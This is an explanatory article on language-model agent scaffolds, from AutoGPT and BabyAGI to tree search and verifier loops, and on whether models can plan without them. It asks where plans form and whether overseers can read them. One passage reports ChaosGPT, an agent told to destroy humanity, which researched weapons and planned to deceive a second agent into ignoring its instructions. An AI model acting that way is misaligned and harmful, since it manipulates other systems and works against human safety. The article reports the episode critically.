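# Agent scaffolds and planning within language models

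## What is a scaffold, and what did AutoGPT do?

An agent scaffold, also called a wrapper or a harness, is code that calls a language model repeatedly and manages its prompts, tools and memory. It lets a model that would otherwise answer one question at a time work towards a goal over many steps, such as searching the web, reading the results and writing a file. AutoGPT, a program released in March 2023, made the idea famous. Language models have since become much better at planning on their own, which raises the question of how much of an agent's planning the scaffold ever supplied.

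Where an AI system's planning happens matters for what one might call goal-directed risk, the risk that the system plans towards an aim its developers and users did not intend. A plan that forms inside a neural network is much harder to find than one in the code, which anyone with access can read.

### From the next word to a plan

A language model predicts how a text continues, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. To produce a token, the computer runs the text so far through all the layers of the network. This is called a forward pass, and it yields a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the longer text through the network again, so a reply of 300 tokens takes about 300 forward passes. The model keeps nothing between requests, so it can use the text of an earlier request only if the new request includes it.

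A model can use its own output as scratch paper because each new token depends on the tokens before it. When asked for 17 times 24, it may first write that 17 times 20 is 340 and 17 times 4 is 68, then add them to get 408. Researchers call this written reasoning a chain of thought.

A tool is something outside the model, such as a search engine or a file system, that the model can use by writing a request in an agreed format. The model produces only text, so other software has to read the request, carry it out and paste the result into the model's next input. As a rule of thumb, a scaffold differs from a tool in that it calls the model instead of being called by it.

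Planning means choosing a sequence of actions because of where it is expected to lead. A person, or a program that has seen many such lists, can write a list of steps under the heading "plan", but this counts as planning only if the expected outcome influenced the choice of steps. A common measure of what a system can achieve this way is the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human needs, that a model completes half the time.

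### AutoGPT's loop

Toran Bruce Richards, who runs a small software company in Edinburgh called Significant Gravitas, uploaded AutoGPT to the code-sharing site GitHub on 30 March 2023 (Kahn, 2023, *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*). AutoGPT called OpenAI's GPT-4, which was then a few weeks old. Richards thought that chatbots were powerful but held back because they couldn't refine their own prompts, and he wanted to apply GPT-4 to "more complex problems that require long-term planning and multiple steps" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2023). The developers promised more on the project's page, *Auto-GPT*, where they said the program would chain together the model's "thoughts" to "autonomously achieve whatever goal you set".

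For example, someone might ask AutoGPT to find out which of a town's two swimming pools opens earlier on Sundays and save the answer in a text file. AutoGPT would go about it like this.

1. The user gives the agent a name, a role and up to five goals. Here the name could be PoolGPT, and the goals could be to find both pools' Sunday hours and to save the name of the earlier one.
2. The code builds a prompt around those goals. A blogger captured one such prompt on 18 April 2023 and printed it whole in *AutoGPT's Prompt* (2023). Below the goals stand some constraints (no help from the user, about 4,000 words of short-term memory), then 19 numbered commands, which range from a Google search to running shell commands and starting further GPT agents. After that come some advice on self-criticism and a fixed format for the reply. The last line asks the model to determine the next command.
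3. GPT-4 replies in the format. One half of the reply has slots for a thought, the reasoning behind it, a long-term plan in short bullets, a criticism, and a summary for the user. The other half names a single command. For the pools, the plan might be to look up each pool, compare the hours and save the result, and the command would be a search for the first pool.
4. The code shows the thoughts on the screen and picks out the command. In the normal mode it waits for the user to press a key in approval. In "continuous" mode it does not wait. Then it runs the search.
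5. The code stores the reply together with the search results. It also turns them into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that lie close together when two texts are alike, so that it can later fetch whichever old entries resemble the matter in hand.
6. The code builds the next prompt from the same goals and commands plus a record of what has happened so far, and asks once more for the next command.

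On the second turn, GPT-4 would probably open the first pool's web page, using a command that takes an address and a question to answer from the page. It would then do the same for the second pool, write the file, and issue the command that marks the task complete and shuts down the program. If all goes well, the whole task takes five or six turns.

In *Decoding Auto-GPT*, Grootendorst walks through the same cycle with an agent whose job was to devise a recipe for vegan chocolate. GPT-4 named the agent RecipeGPT and wrote its five sub-goals at the start. Grootendorst traces the format of the replies to ReAct, a prompting method in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting, and calls it one of AutoGPT's "superpowers".

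In these six steps, GPT-4 does the planning. The code doesn't work out that both pools' hours must be known before they can be compared, or weigh one approach against another. The prompt includes a request for a plan, and GPT-4 writes one. The code extracts only the command from the response and does not act on the plan. The plan has an effect because it goes into the next prompt as text, where it may influence what GPT-4 writes next. The scaffold provides repetition, a memory, a way to act on the world, and a response format with a field for the plan.

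The scaffold also did little checking. When GPT-4 marked the task complete, AutoGPT accepted this without verifying it. The developers put the request for the next command at the very end of the prompt, because the memories and old messages before it could distract the model from choosing one.

### BabyAGI's task list

Two days before Richards released AutoGPT, Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist in Seattle, posted a similar system. In Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *AI Agents, VC Insights on AI, and Building in Public*, Nakajima says he had been watching people use ChatGPT as a "co-founder" for their start-ups. He noticed that they did whatever ChatGPT told them to, so he tried to remove the person. He asked himself how he worked, and realized that he kept a to-do list, started at the top, added tasks as they came up, and reordered the list now and then.

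BabyAGI implements that to-do list in code. The user supplies an objective and a first task. The program takes the top task off the list, sends it to the model with the objective and some stored results from earlier tasks, and stores the answer. It then uses a second prompt to get any new tasks from the model, based on the objective, the latest result and the current list. It uses a third to have the model sort the list by priority, then repeats the process with the new top task. Nakajima describes the program as three prompts in an endless loop, and the published version had 105 lines of code.

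In the swimming pool example, AutoGPT's plan would be a few bullets inside GPT-4's replies, and it could change from one turn to the next. BabyAGI would store "find the north pool's hours", "find the south pool's hours" and "compare" as separate entries in a list, and its code would run them one at a time and have the list revised after each. The model still generated and ranked the tasks, but the code set the routine of splitting, doing and re-ranking them. BabyAGI therefore had somewhat more of its planning in code than AutoGPT did, though it was a much shorter program.

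The original BabyAGI could not find out when a pool opens because it had no tools. To "execute" a task, it sent the task to the model and got text back, which might include plausible but invented opening hours. Kahn noted at the time that Nakajima's first version did not carry out its responses, although other developers soon built versions that did. In *BabyAGI*, from the documentation of LangChain, a popular software kit for chaining prompts, a run without tools successfully produces a list of tasks but gets no concrete results from executing them.

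### Popularity, loops and ChaosGPT

AutoGPT became the top trending project on GitHub within weeks. By the time Grootendorst wrote about it, more than 140,000 users had starred (bookmarked) it. Nakajima recalls that his first video quickly reached a million views, and that by the end of the following week dozens of small teams were building on his code. People posted videos of agents that looked for sales leads, researched products, prepared podcasts, and wrote and tested software.

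Videos of AutoGPT were more common than useful results. Users found that it got stuck in loops, strayed off topic or left tasks unfinished. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2*, from the same weeks, said that such agents "struggle with long-term planning and repeat their own mistakes".

These failures follow from how the loop works. Suppose the first pool's web page does not give Sunday hours, so GPT-4 searches again in slightly different words and lands on the same page. If the record of the first attempt has dropped out of the prompt, or the summary omits it, the model tends to make much the same choice again because its input is much the same, and the code does not detect the repetition. A misreading is worse than a gap in the record, because it is saved to memory and returns to the prompt on every later turn as if it were a finding.

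Getting stuck in a loop also cost money, since OpenAI charged for every call. At GPT-4's lowest rate at the time, 3 cents per 1,000 input tokens, a prompt that filled the 4,000-word memory cost about 16 cents, not counting the model's output. Fifty such prompts would cost about 8 dollars. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told Kahn that accidental bills were the most immediate risk these programs posed.

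The agents had some uses, though the evidence here is anecdotal and comes from two enthusiasts. Some months later Nakajima was regularly using descendants of BabyAGI. Before a call with a large company, he would have one research the company's business units and propose three uses of language models for each. For a company with seven units, this gave him 21 ideas, and he could skip the bad ones. He advised giving agents work that people wish they had time for, and keeping them away from anything critical. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed him, said the only agent that had really impressed him was the version of ChatGPT that could write and run code. When it hit a problem in a dataset, it tried a few things and got past it.

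The best-known run of AutoGPT was a stunt in early April 2023, when an anonymous user set up an agent called ChaosGPT and gave it five goals: destroy humanity, establish global dominance, cause chaos and destruction, control people through manipulation, and attain immortality. According to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*, the agent was a modified AutoGPT running on GPT-3.5, GPT-4's weaker predecessor. It ran in continuous mode, so no human approved the individual steps.

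ChaosGPT began by googling the most destructive weapons. It found the Tsar Bomba, the nuclear bomb that the Soviet Union tested in 1961, and planned to tweet about it to attract followers interested in such weapons. It also started a second GPT-3.5 agent to help with the research. When that agent replied that it was focused only on peace, ChaosGPT drew up a plan to deceive it into ignoring its instructions. The plan failed, and ChaosGPT went back to Google. Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* reported that its only effect on the world was two tweets from an account with 19 followers.

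Much of this behaviour came from the prompt. The blogger captured the prompt for an "Entrepreneur-GPT", whose goals were to increase its net worth, grow a Twitter account and run several businesses. Replacing those few lines can turn it into an agent that aims to destroy the world, with the same model and practically the same code. The Decoder's account includes the odd detail that ChaosGPT meant to manipulate humanity strictly within the law. This is probably because AutoGPT's standard prompt includes an instruction to pursue strategies "with no legal complications", which presumably nobody had removed.

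ChaosGPT is a poor example of goal-directed risk in the sense used here, because its user intended the aim and typed it in. The Center for AI Safety drew a different lesson, about misuse. It wrote that ChaosGPT lacked both the intelligence and the means to cause harm, but that if somebody builds a system with both, it will take only one person to ask it to. That seems right, and it does not depend on where agents do their planning. The attempt to deceive the other agent is more interesting here, because no one had listed deception among the goals. The model came up with it as a step toward them. The attempt was feeble, though, and one run of GPT-3.5 in a theatrical role is very weak evidence of anything.

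AutoGPT's developers later presented it as a platform to build, deploy and run agents, and the software index ecosyste.ms recorded about 178,000 stars for it. Nakajima moved the original BabyAGI into an archive in September 2024, also according to ecosyste.ms.

### Why a short program looked important

In the interview, Labenz explains the excitement by saying that before 2023, many people thought of agents and language models as separate kinds of system. Agents were systems like those made by the company DeepMind, trained intensively for one narrow domain and often superhuman in it. Language models were quite good at many things but weren't directed at any particular goal. Then people found that three prompts and a loop could get a language model to pursue an objective, keep track of its own state and update its plans, or at least produce text that looked like it was doing so. Etzioni told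 Kahn that agents built on GPT could be much more powerful than the language models alone, and that it was easy to imagine them becoming difficult to control.

One view is that the loop makes the agent, because a language model is a text predictor with no aims and programmers add agency from outside, in code they can read, log and switch off. Another is that the loop only gave the model a chance to use an ability it already had, however weakly. AutoGPT's design fits the second view better than its reputation does, since GPT-4 filled in the field marked "plan". But GPT-4 planned so badly that both views were reasonable in 2023. People could blame the scaffold for its crude memory, or the model, since a competent planner would have left itself better notes.

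### Where the plan is made

To settle such a dispute one has to ask where a given plan comes from, and there are three places to look.

The code around the model can make the plan. BabyAGI's cycle of splitting and re-ranking tasks is a mild case. Researchers in the same period developed stronger versions, in which a program generates many possible next steps, has the model score them, and keeps the best. The model is then one component, and the program compares the alternatives.

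A model can write a plan as part of its reasoning. AutoGPT's bullets are an example, and so are the steps that a model writes out before answering a question, even when no agent is involved. The model produces the plan over a series of forward passes, each of which reads the text generated by the earlier ones. Like AutoGPT's loop, this process feeds output back in as input, but it is built into every language model that generates text.

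A model can also plan in its activations, the numbers the network computes during a forward pass, which never appear as text. For example, it might settle on a rhyme before it writes the line that leads up to it. Researchers call this latent planning. Finding out whether it happens requires experiments on the network's internals, because it would not be visible in the code or the text.

One agent can use all of these places at once. Something in GPT-4's activations produced its particular bullets about the swimming pools, and BabyAGI's code would then have queued and reordered them. The places also differ in how well an outsider can inspect them. Anyone who has the code can read it. Written reasoning is also readable, though it may not fully explain why the model acts as it does. Activations are millions of numbers, and the special methods needed to read them work only in part.

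This is why the phrase "needs no scaffold" causes so much confusion. People use it for at least two claims.

The weaker claim is that the model needs no code that plans. A model that acts still needs some code, because software has to run the search and return the result. But that code can be a simple loop in which the model chooses an action, receives the result and repeats, with no task list, separate critic or planning module. There can also be no such code, as when a model answers a planning problem without tools or any code that splits or checks the task. This last case is unaided planning, even if the model writes out its reasoning at length.

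The stronger claim is that the model doesn't need written reasoning either. It would have to work out the consequences of its possible actions within its forward passes and output the right action directly.

A model can satisfy the weaker claim and completely fail the stronger one. Given the task about the two pools and a bare loop, it may write that it needs both sets of hours, fetch them, notice that one page is out of date, look for a newer one and save the right answer. If it is allowed to write only commands, it may lose track of the task after the first search. If only the weaker claim holds, someone overseeing the system can still read the plan, because it has moved from the program into a transcript. If the stronger claim holds, the plan may not be written down anywhere.

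## How do prompts and scaffolds get a plan out of a model?

AutoGPT got plans from GPT-4 by including a field for a plan in the reply format. Researchers had more careful methods before AutoGPT appeared and published many more in the following year. The simplest change only the prompt. In others, code keeps several possible next steps, has the model compare them, and returns to an earlier step when a path fails. A few use conventional software for the search or the checking, so the model only drafts or translates.

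### Asking for steps

In step-by-step prompting, or chain-of-thought prompting, the prompt includes a few worked solutions before the question, or just an instruction to think step by step. The model writes out its reasoning and then its answer. The code sends one prompt and reads one reply, so the model does any planning.

A later version of chain-of-thought prompting asks the model to plan first by dividing the problem into subproblems, which it then solves one at a time. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) report in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* that this method roughly matched ordinary chain-of-thought prompting on arithmetic and commonsense questions, even though its prompt contained no worked examples.

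Code can also send the same question many times and return the most common answer. This works for questions with one short answer but is little use for plans, because two good plans for the same task rarely match word for word.

In a single chain of steps, if the second step is wrong, the model tends to build the third on it, and the code cannot return to an earlier step.

### ReAct: acting and looking

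A plan for a task in the world has to change as results come in. ReAct does this with a loop.

1. The prompt contains the task, the permitted actions and a few examples. To make the examples, people did similar tasks themselves and typed their thoughts in between.
2. The model writes a thought, such as a list of things to look up, and then an action.
3. The code carries out the action and adds the result to the prompt.
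4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the model issues a "finish" action or runs out of turns.

Like the plans in AutoGPT's replies, a thought only changes the text that the model reads on the next turn. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) tested whether that mattered by running Google's PaLM model on ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated household, where the agent gets tasks such as examining a paper under a desk lamp. The agent completed 71% of 134 games with the best ReAct prompt, and 45% with the best prompt that had the thoughts deleted from its examples. In one game without thoughts, the agent kept trying to take a pepper shaker from a sink that did not contain one.

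*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the explanation. It attributes ReAct's success on ALFWorld to how closely the examples resembled the test games, and reports that trivial changes to the examples, such as substituting synonyms, could make the agent perform worse. If so, ReAct's plans were partly human plans that the model adapted. This does not fully explain the gap between 71% and 45%, because Yao and colleagues used the same examples in both conditions. Perhaps written thoughts helped, but did not need to alternate with the actions.

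Like AutoGPT, ReAct agents also tended to repeat earlier thoughts and actions word for word. The ReAct loop is still in use despite this, and METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, calls the loop with nothing added "ReAct".

### Reflexion: trying again with notes

Reflexion wraps a second loop around the first.

1. The model attempts the whole task, often in a ReAct loop.
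2. An evaluator scores the attempt. This can be a test, a hand-written rule or another call to a model.
3. If the attempt failed, the model receives the record of it and writes a short note on what went wrong and what to do instead.
4. The code resets the task, puts the latest notes (usually no more than three) into the prompt, and starts again.

On ALFWorld, *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) tested an agent that kept notes on its failed attempts. The code ended an attempt if the agent kept repeating an action and getting the same response, or if it took more than 30 actions. With this rule and the notes, the agent solved 130 of the 134 games over 12 trials. An agent that could start over but kept no notes stopped improving after the sixth or seventh trial. In many of the failures that the notes fixed, the agent had believed it was holding something it had never picked up,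 and had acted on that belief for many moves.

Reflexion's code determines when to abandon an attempt and start over, and the model generates the changes to try. The weak point is the evaluator. In a question-answering test, the agent received feedback on whether each answer was right, which is rarely available outside a benchmark. Shinn and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on the model's ability to evaluate itself or on hand-written rules, and that it does not guarantee success. Reflexion is still in use, for example in *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026), which combines it with ReAct and again uses a memory of three notes.

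### Tree of thoughts and the Game of 24

Reflexion improves one attempt at a time. Tree of thoughts keeps several unfinished attempts open at once and compares them.

The standard demonstration is the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers, using each once, by addition, subtraction, multiplication or division to make 24. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). *Algorithm of Thoughts* (2023) puts the number of distinct expressions for any four numbers at nearly 13,000. The first move can make the puzzle unsolvable. For example, a player who starts with 4 + 9 = 13 is left with 10, 13 and 13, which cannot make 24.

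For this game, tree of thoughts works as follows.

1. The code gives the model the numbers that are left, and the model proposes several next steps, such as "13 − 9 = 4 (left: 4, 4, 10)".
2. The code has the model judge whether each proposal can still lead to 24. The model tries a few combinations and answers "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The code collects three such verdicts for each proposal.
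3. The code keeps the five best proposals and drops the rest.
4. The code repeats this from each of the five. After three rounds each branch is down to a single number, and the model writes out the best branch as an equation.

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, tried this with GPT-4 on 100 fairly hard games.

| Method | Games solved |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | 7.3% |
| Step-by-step prompting | 4% |
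| Most common answer from 100 chains of thought | 9% |
| Up to ten revisions, with the model told when it was wrong | 27% |
| At least one correct answer among 100 chains | 49% |
| Tree of thoughts, keeping one proposal per round | 45% |
| Tree of thoughts, keeping five | 74% |

These results are dated, since they describe GPT-4 as it was in May 2023, but they clearly show what the code contributed. About 60% of the step-by-step attempts could no longer succeed after the first equation, and step-by-step prompting has no way to take an equation back. More computation alone does not explain the gain. A hundred separate chains generated more text per game than the tree did (6,700 tokens against 5,500) and found a solution much less often, although the tree cost more in total (74 cents a game against 47).

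The results still depended on the model's ability. With the same kind of tree, GPT-3.5 solved only 19% of the games. It solved 31% when GPT-4 judged its proposals, while GPT-4's proposals judged by GPT-3.5 solved 64%, so the quality of the proposals mattered more than the quality of the judgements, at least in this game. Wrong judgements did more harm in crosswords, where they led the code to discard correct entries. For example, GPT-4 mistook the obsolete word "agend" for a misspelling. On school mathematics problems, where step-by-step prompting already scored 86%, a simple tree raised the score only to 90%.

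In this method, part of the planning happens in the code. GPT-4 answered many small questions but was never given the whole tree, and the program kept the alternatives and chose among them. *Algorithm of Thoughts* instead tries to get the model to do the search itself, without external tools. *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (Sel, Jia and Jin, 2025) improves on that method and reports that the improved version beat earlier methods and human baselines on planning benchmarks with no outside feedback. If that result holds up, a better prompt can move the search from the code into the model's written reasoning.

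### LATS: search with real feedback

Tree of thoughts relies on the model's evaluation of each step, while Language Agent Tree Search (LATS) carries out the steps and uses the results. LATS adapts Monte Carlo tree search, a method that became well known through Go-playing programs.

1. Starting from the beginning of the task, the code picks the branch with the highest score at each fork, until it reaches a point from which it has not yet explored.
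2. The model proposes several actions there. The code tries each one and records the result.
3. The model grades each new position. The code combines the grade with a measure of how often the model proposed the same action.
4. The code follows the most promising line until the attempt ends.
5. The code passes the outcome back up the branch, updating the average result and the number of visits at every position along it.
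6. After a failure, the model writes a note like those in Reflexion, which goes into later prompts.

The score in the first step is V + w × √(ln P / N). V is the average result from that branch so far, N is the number of times the code has visited it, P is the number of visits to the fork above it, and w is a constant that sets how much to favour exploration. Suppose w is 1 and the code has passed a fork 12 times. It took the left branch ten times, with an average result of 0.6, and the right branch twice, with an average of 0.4. The left branch scores about 1.1 and the right about 1.5, so the code takes the right branch next. That branch has the lower average, but two visits are too few to rule it out.

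*Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2023) tested LATS on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. Each action was a complete program, and the feedback came from tests that a model had written. GPT-3.5 solved 46.9% of the problems with step-by-step prompting and 83.8% with LATS, slightly more than GPT-4 solved without search (80.1%). GPT-4 reached 92.7% with LATS. Its gain of 13 points was smaller than GPT-3.5's gain of 37, partly because it had less room to improve.

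LATS got 63% right in a question-answering test. Its score fell to 37% without the model's grades and to 58% without the notes, so most of the benefit came from distinguishing good positions from bad ones. Zhou and colleagues found that the notes were often too generic to help in a simulated online shop.

LATS has two main drawbacks. First, it uses a lot of computation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 50 to 200 rounds as typical for one decision. Second, it has to be able to return to earlier states. This is easy when the state of the task is just text, because the code can paste an earlier version back into the prompt, but an agent can't undo an action like sending an email.

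### Plan first, or compare before each step

Plan-then-execute uses less compute. The model writes a complete plan in one reply, and the code stores the steps as a list and calls a model once for each step. Some versions generate a new plan when a step fails. BabyAGI was similar but revised its list after every task.

Davidson and colleagues describe a version for programming called Parsel. A model breaks the problem into functions and describes them in plain language, with tests. A second model writes several implementations of each function, and Parsel runs combinations of them against the tests. Parsel solved 25.5% of the problems in a programming benchmark, while two earlier systems solved at most 14.5%.

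A model that plans first commits to its plan when it has the least information. An agent that plans to compare two pools' Sunday hours may find at the first step that one pool has closed for repairs. If the code only works through the steps in order, the comparison stays in the plan. Models can stick to a plan even when the code lets them change it. METR describes a run in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 drew up a four-step plan, noticed only at step four that its solution was not very good, and submitted it anyway.

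Triframe, a scaffold that METR built, reconsiders before every action.

1. An adviser, which is a separate call to a model, suggests a strategy.
2. Several further calls, running in parallel, each propose an action.
3. Several more calls, also in parallel, compare and rate the proposals.
4. The code carries out only the proposal with the highest rating, and the cycle starts again.

LATS tries several actions and keeps what works, whereas Triframe chooses among proposed actions before executing any of them, so it can be used where actions are irreversible. However, Triframe's raters rely only on the model's judgement. If the model has misunderstood the task, the adviser, proposers and raters may well all make the same mistake.

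### Giving the search to a planner

A conventional program can check all 13,000 expressions in the Game of 24 almost instantly. Having a language model search them is slow and serves only as a demonstration. When a problem has exact rules, it may be better to have the model read the request, which conventional software can't do, and leave the search to a program.

LLM+P uses a classical planner, a search program that finds sequences of actions for formally specified problems. These problems are usually written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which lists each action with its preconditions and effects. In Blocksworld, a standard test about stacking blocks, the "pick up" action requires the block to be on the table with nothing on top of it and the robot's arm to be empty. Afterwards, the arm is holding the block.

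1. The model translates a description in ordinary language into PDDL.
2. The planner searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal.
3. The model translates that sequence back into ordinary language.

In *LLM+P* (2023), a language model combined with a planner found optimal plans for most of the robot-planning problems tested, while language models alone failed to produce even workable plans for most of them. This result doesn't show whether models can plan, since the model only translated the problems into PDDL. The planner's guarantee also applies only to the PDDL file. If the translation leaves out the condition that the arm must be empty, the planner may return a plan that is valid for the file but requires the robot to hold two blocks at once.

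### Giving the checking to a verifier

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, and his colleagues propose a different approach, called LLM-Modulo, in which the model generates complete plans and other software checks whether they work.

1. The model drafts a plan.
2. One or more verifiers check it against a formal description of the problem.
3. If they find errors, the code puts those errors into a new prompt and the model drafts again.
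4. The loop ends when a plan passes or the budget runs out.

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) argues that language models can neither plan nor check their own plans, but know a great deal about the world and are good at suggesting candidate plans. Its framework therefore runs a loop in which the model proposes plans and an external verifier checks them. If the verifier is sound and the formal description of the problem is correct, the system never accepts a faulty plan. But if the model never drafts a correct plan, the loop continues until the budget runs out without finding one.

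The proposal grew out of experiments in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, a 2023 study by Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues, including Kambhampati. Step-by-step prompting hardly helped GPT-4 in Blocksworld. Its success rate was 34.3% with an ordinary worked example and 35.6% with one that tracked the position of every block. GPT-4's plans did improve over repeated rounds when it received error reports from an external verifier called VAL. LPG, a planner that repairs plans, needed fewer search steps when it started from the models' faulty plans than from an empty or random plan, so the faulty plans still contained something useful.

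Valmeekam and colleagues also warn against using a person as the verifier, because someone who keeps pointing out flaws until the model produces a good plan may be doing the planning without noticing. They compare this to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's reactions. A program like VAL is safer because its feedback is fixed in advance and can be inspected. Even so, the plan should be credited to the whole loop, because the model supplied the steps, the verifier ruled out the bad ones, and neither would have found the plan alone.

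### What the methods were worth in 2023

These results are hard to compare because every method had its own benchmark. Davidson and colleagues tried to put them on one scale, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which the computing power used in training would have to increase to improve a model's score as much as a technique does. If the technique helps as much as training with five times the computing power, its gain is 5.

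They estimated that step-by-step prompting was equivalent to at least a ninefold increase in training compute on many benchmarks. On some mathematics problems, it improved a version of PaLM with 62 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) more than switching to the 540-billion-parameter version, which took about nine times the training compute. They estimated the gain from LATS at more than tenfold, because it lifted GPT-3.5 past GPT-4 on HumanEval and they believed GPT-4 had taken ten times the compute to train. They had too little data to estimate the gain from tree of thoughts. Most of the 14 techniques they analysed had gains above fivefold, and some above twentyfold, but these included tools and extra training as well as prompts and scaffolds.

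These methods cost more to run. Step-by-step prompting made replies up to ten times as long, and LATS multiplied the running cost by about 80. For someone with a few hard problems, this is still much cheaper than training a larger model, which costs millions of dollars.

The estimates are rough, as Davidson and colleagues acknowledge. They ran no experiments of their own and took the numbers from the papers that introduced each technique, which are likely to show it at its best. Their estimated gain for LATS is about 10 or about 400 depending on the benchmark, and they got the higher figure, on a question-answering benchmark, by drawing a line through two data points. When they looked at step-by-step prompting in somewhat newer models, the gains were smaller.

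### Why a check can matter so much

Small error rates add up over a long task. If a model gets each step of a 50-step task right 95% of the time, its chance of getting all 50 right is 0.95 to the power of 50, or about 8%.

Now suppose the scaffold includes a check that catches nine errors in ten and allows one retry per step. A step succeeds if the first attempt is right, which happens 95% of the time. It also succeeds if the first attempt is wrong, the check catches the error and the second attempt is right, which adds 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 4.3 percentage points. Each step now succeeds about 99.3% of the time, and the whole task about 70% of the time.

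| Success per step | Steps in the task | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 8% | 70% |
| 99.9% | 50 | 95% | 99.5% |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 37% | 90% |

The check greatly improves the weaker model's results but adds less than five points to the stronger model's on a 50-step task. This is one reason to expect scaffolds to matter less as models improve. But people give better models longer tasks, and the last row shows that over 1,000 steps the check still helps a lot, even with an error rate of one in a thousand.

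The calculation assumes that errors are independent, both across steps and between a first attempt and its retry. It also assumes that the check never rejects a good step, that the agent can undo a step the check has caught, and that any uncaught error makes the task fail. Real agents often violate the independence assumption, as AutoGPT did when a nearly identical prompt led it to repeat a mistake. If the retry succeeds only half the time, the 70% falls to about 25%, and if it always fails, the check doesn't help. Reflexion's notes and the verifier's error messages are useful partly because they make the second prompt different from the first.

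A model can also be too weak to benefit from a scaffold. At a single step, the check adds 0.9 × p × (1 − p) to the chance of getting the step right, where p is the model's chance without the check. This gain is largest when p is one half and falls to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. In the Game of 24, the tree raised GPT-3.5's score by 16 points and GPT-4's by 70, probably because GPT-3.5 rarely proposed a good step for the code to keep. A scaffold helps most when the model errs often but can get the step right on another try.

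Checking also helps most when errors are easy to detect. If the check catches only half of them, the 70% falls to about 26%. Arithmetic, code with good tests and plans with formal rules can all be checked accurately with little effort, and most of the striking results came from tasks like these. The swimming pools' hours are harder to check. If a web page gives last year's Sunday hours, a rater who reads the same page will approve the answer, and finding the error may take a phone call to the pool.

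## Can a model solve planning problems with no scaffold?

In 2023 the evidence suggested that a model could not solve planning problems without a scaffold. The best language model at the time failed most easy formal planning problems, which have exact rules and solutions that a program can check. Since then, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has solved more problems on a hard benchmark than planners that won an international competition, with no tools and one attempt per problem. But GPT-5, which matched an established planner on the same benchmark, solved at most 30% of a set of sliding-tile puzzles on its first attempt.

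### Blocks, rules and a validator

A formal planning problem consists of an initial state, a set of actions and a goal. The state is a list of facts, such as "block C is on block A". Each action's preconditions and effects are also lists of facts. A plan works if it leads from the initial state to a state where the goal holds.

Suppose that in Blocksworld block C is on block A, block B stands beside them on the table, and the robot's arm is empty. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The shortest plan has six actions:

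1. Unstack C from A.
2. Put C on the table.
3. Pick up B.
4. Stack B on C.
5. Pick up A.
6. Stack A on B.

After the second action, A and B are both free. Stacking A on B at once would achieve half of the goal, but A would then have to come off again before B could go onto C. Planning well requires accounting for how one part of the goal gets in the way of another.

A validator is a program that replays a plan from the initial state, checking each action's preconditions and then applying its effects. It accepts the plan if every action was possible and the goal holds at the end. If a model's plan for the tower began with "pick up A", the validator would reject it at the first step because C is on top of A. Replaying a plan is easy even when finding one is hard. A plan of 1,000 steps takes 1,000 small checks, whereas the number of arrangements a planner might have to search grows from 13 for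 three blocks to 501 for five and about 59 million for ten.

The validator checks whether a plan works, which is hard to do for less clearly defined tasks. In a 2023 column for Communications of the ACM, Kambhampati complained that people credit models with planning after reading a "wedding plan" that nobody intends to execute and whose steps may conflict. But a validator can't show whether a model recalled a valid plan from memory or worked it out from the rules.

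### The case against, in 2023

Valmeekam and colleagues found that only about 12% of GPT-4's plans, averaged across domains, ran without errors and reached the goal. That average seems to include two disguised versions of Blocksworld. GPT-4 did best on ordinary Blocksworld, where it solved about a third of the problems, which had three to five blocks. In a logistics domain, where trucks carry packages within cities and aeroplanes carry them between cities, it solved 14% of problems with a worked example in the prompt and 7.5% without. People did much better on the Blocksworld problems. Of 50 volunteers given one each, 39 found a valid plan, and 35 of those plans were as short as possible.

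When Valmeekam and colleagues re-marked GPT-4's Blocksworld plans as if any action were possible at any time and no action ever undid a fact, about 39% still missed the goal. GPT-4's errors therefore went beyond breaking the rules. Extra training did not help GPT-3 much. It solved about 20% of the test set after training on 1,000 solved Blocksworld problems.

The most damaging result came when Valmeekam and colleagues renamed the actions and facts but left the rules alone. "Pick up" became "attack", and "unstack" became "feast". A conventional planner treats the two versions as the same problem. Without a worked example, GPT-4 produced 210 correct plans out of 600 with the original names and only one with the new names. It produced none when the names were random strings.

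Kambhampati's explanation was that language models perform "universal approximate retrieval", meaning they produce something close to what they have seen. He compared this to the interview question about why manhole covers are round. The first candidates to answer it may have shown some reasoning, but a good answer today mostly shows that the candidate has practised interview questions. He used renaming to tell retrieval from reasoning, since it hampers retrieval but should not matter to a system that works from the rules.

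Renaming is a good test, but it is harsher than it looks. A person would also find it harder to "feast" one block from another, and the volunteers saw only the ordinary names. A lower score therefore shows that the names helped, but the model could still be doing some planning. A fall from 210 to one, however, suggests that the model had almost no ability to plan without the ordinary names.

Renaming has caused smaller drops in more recent work. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gradually renamed the Blocksworld facts while keeping the underlying problems and their shortest plans identical. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with no renaming to 40.0% with everything renamed.

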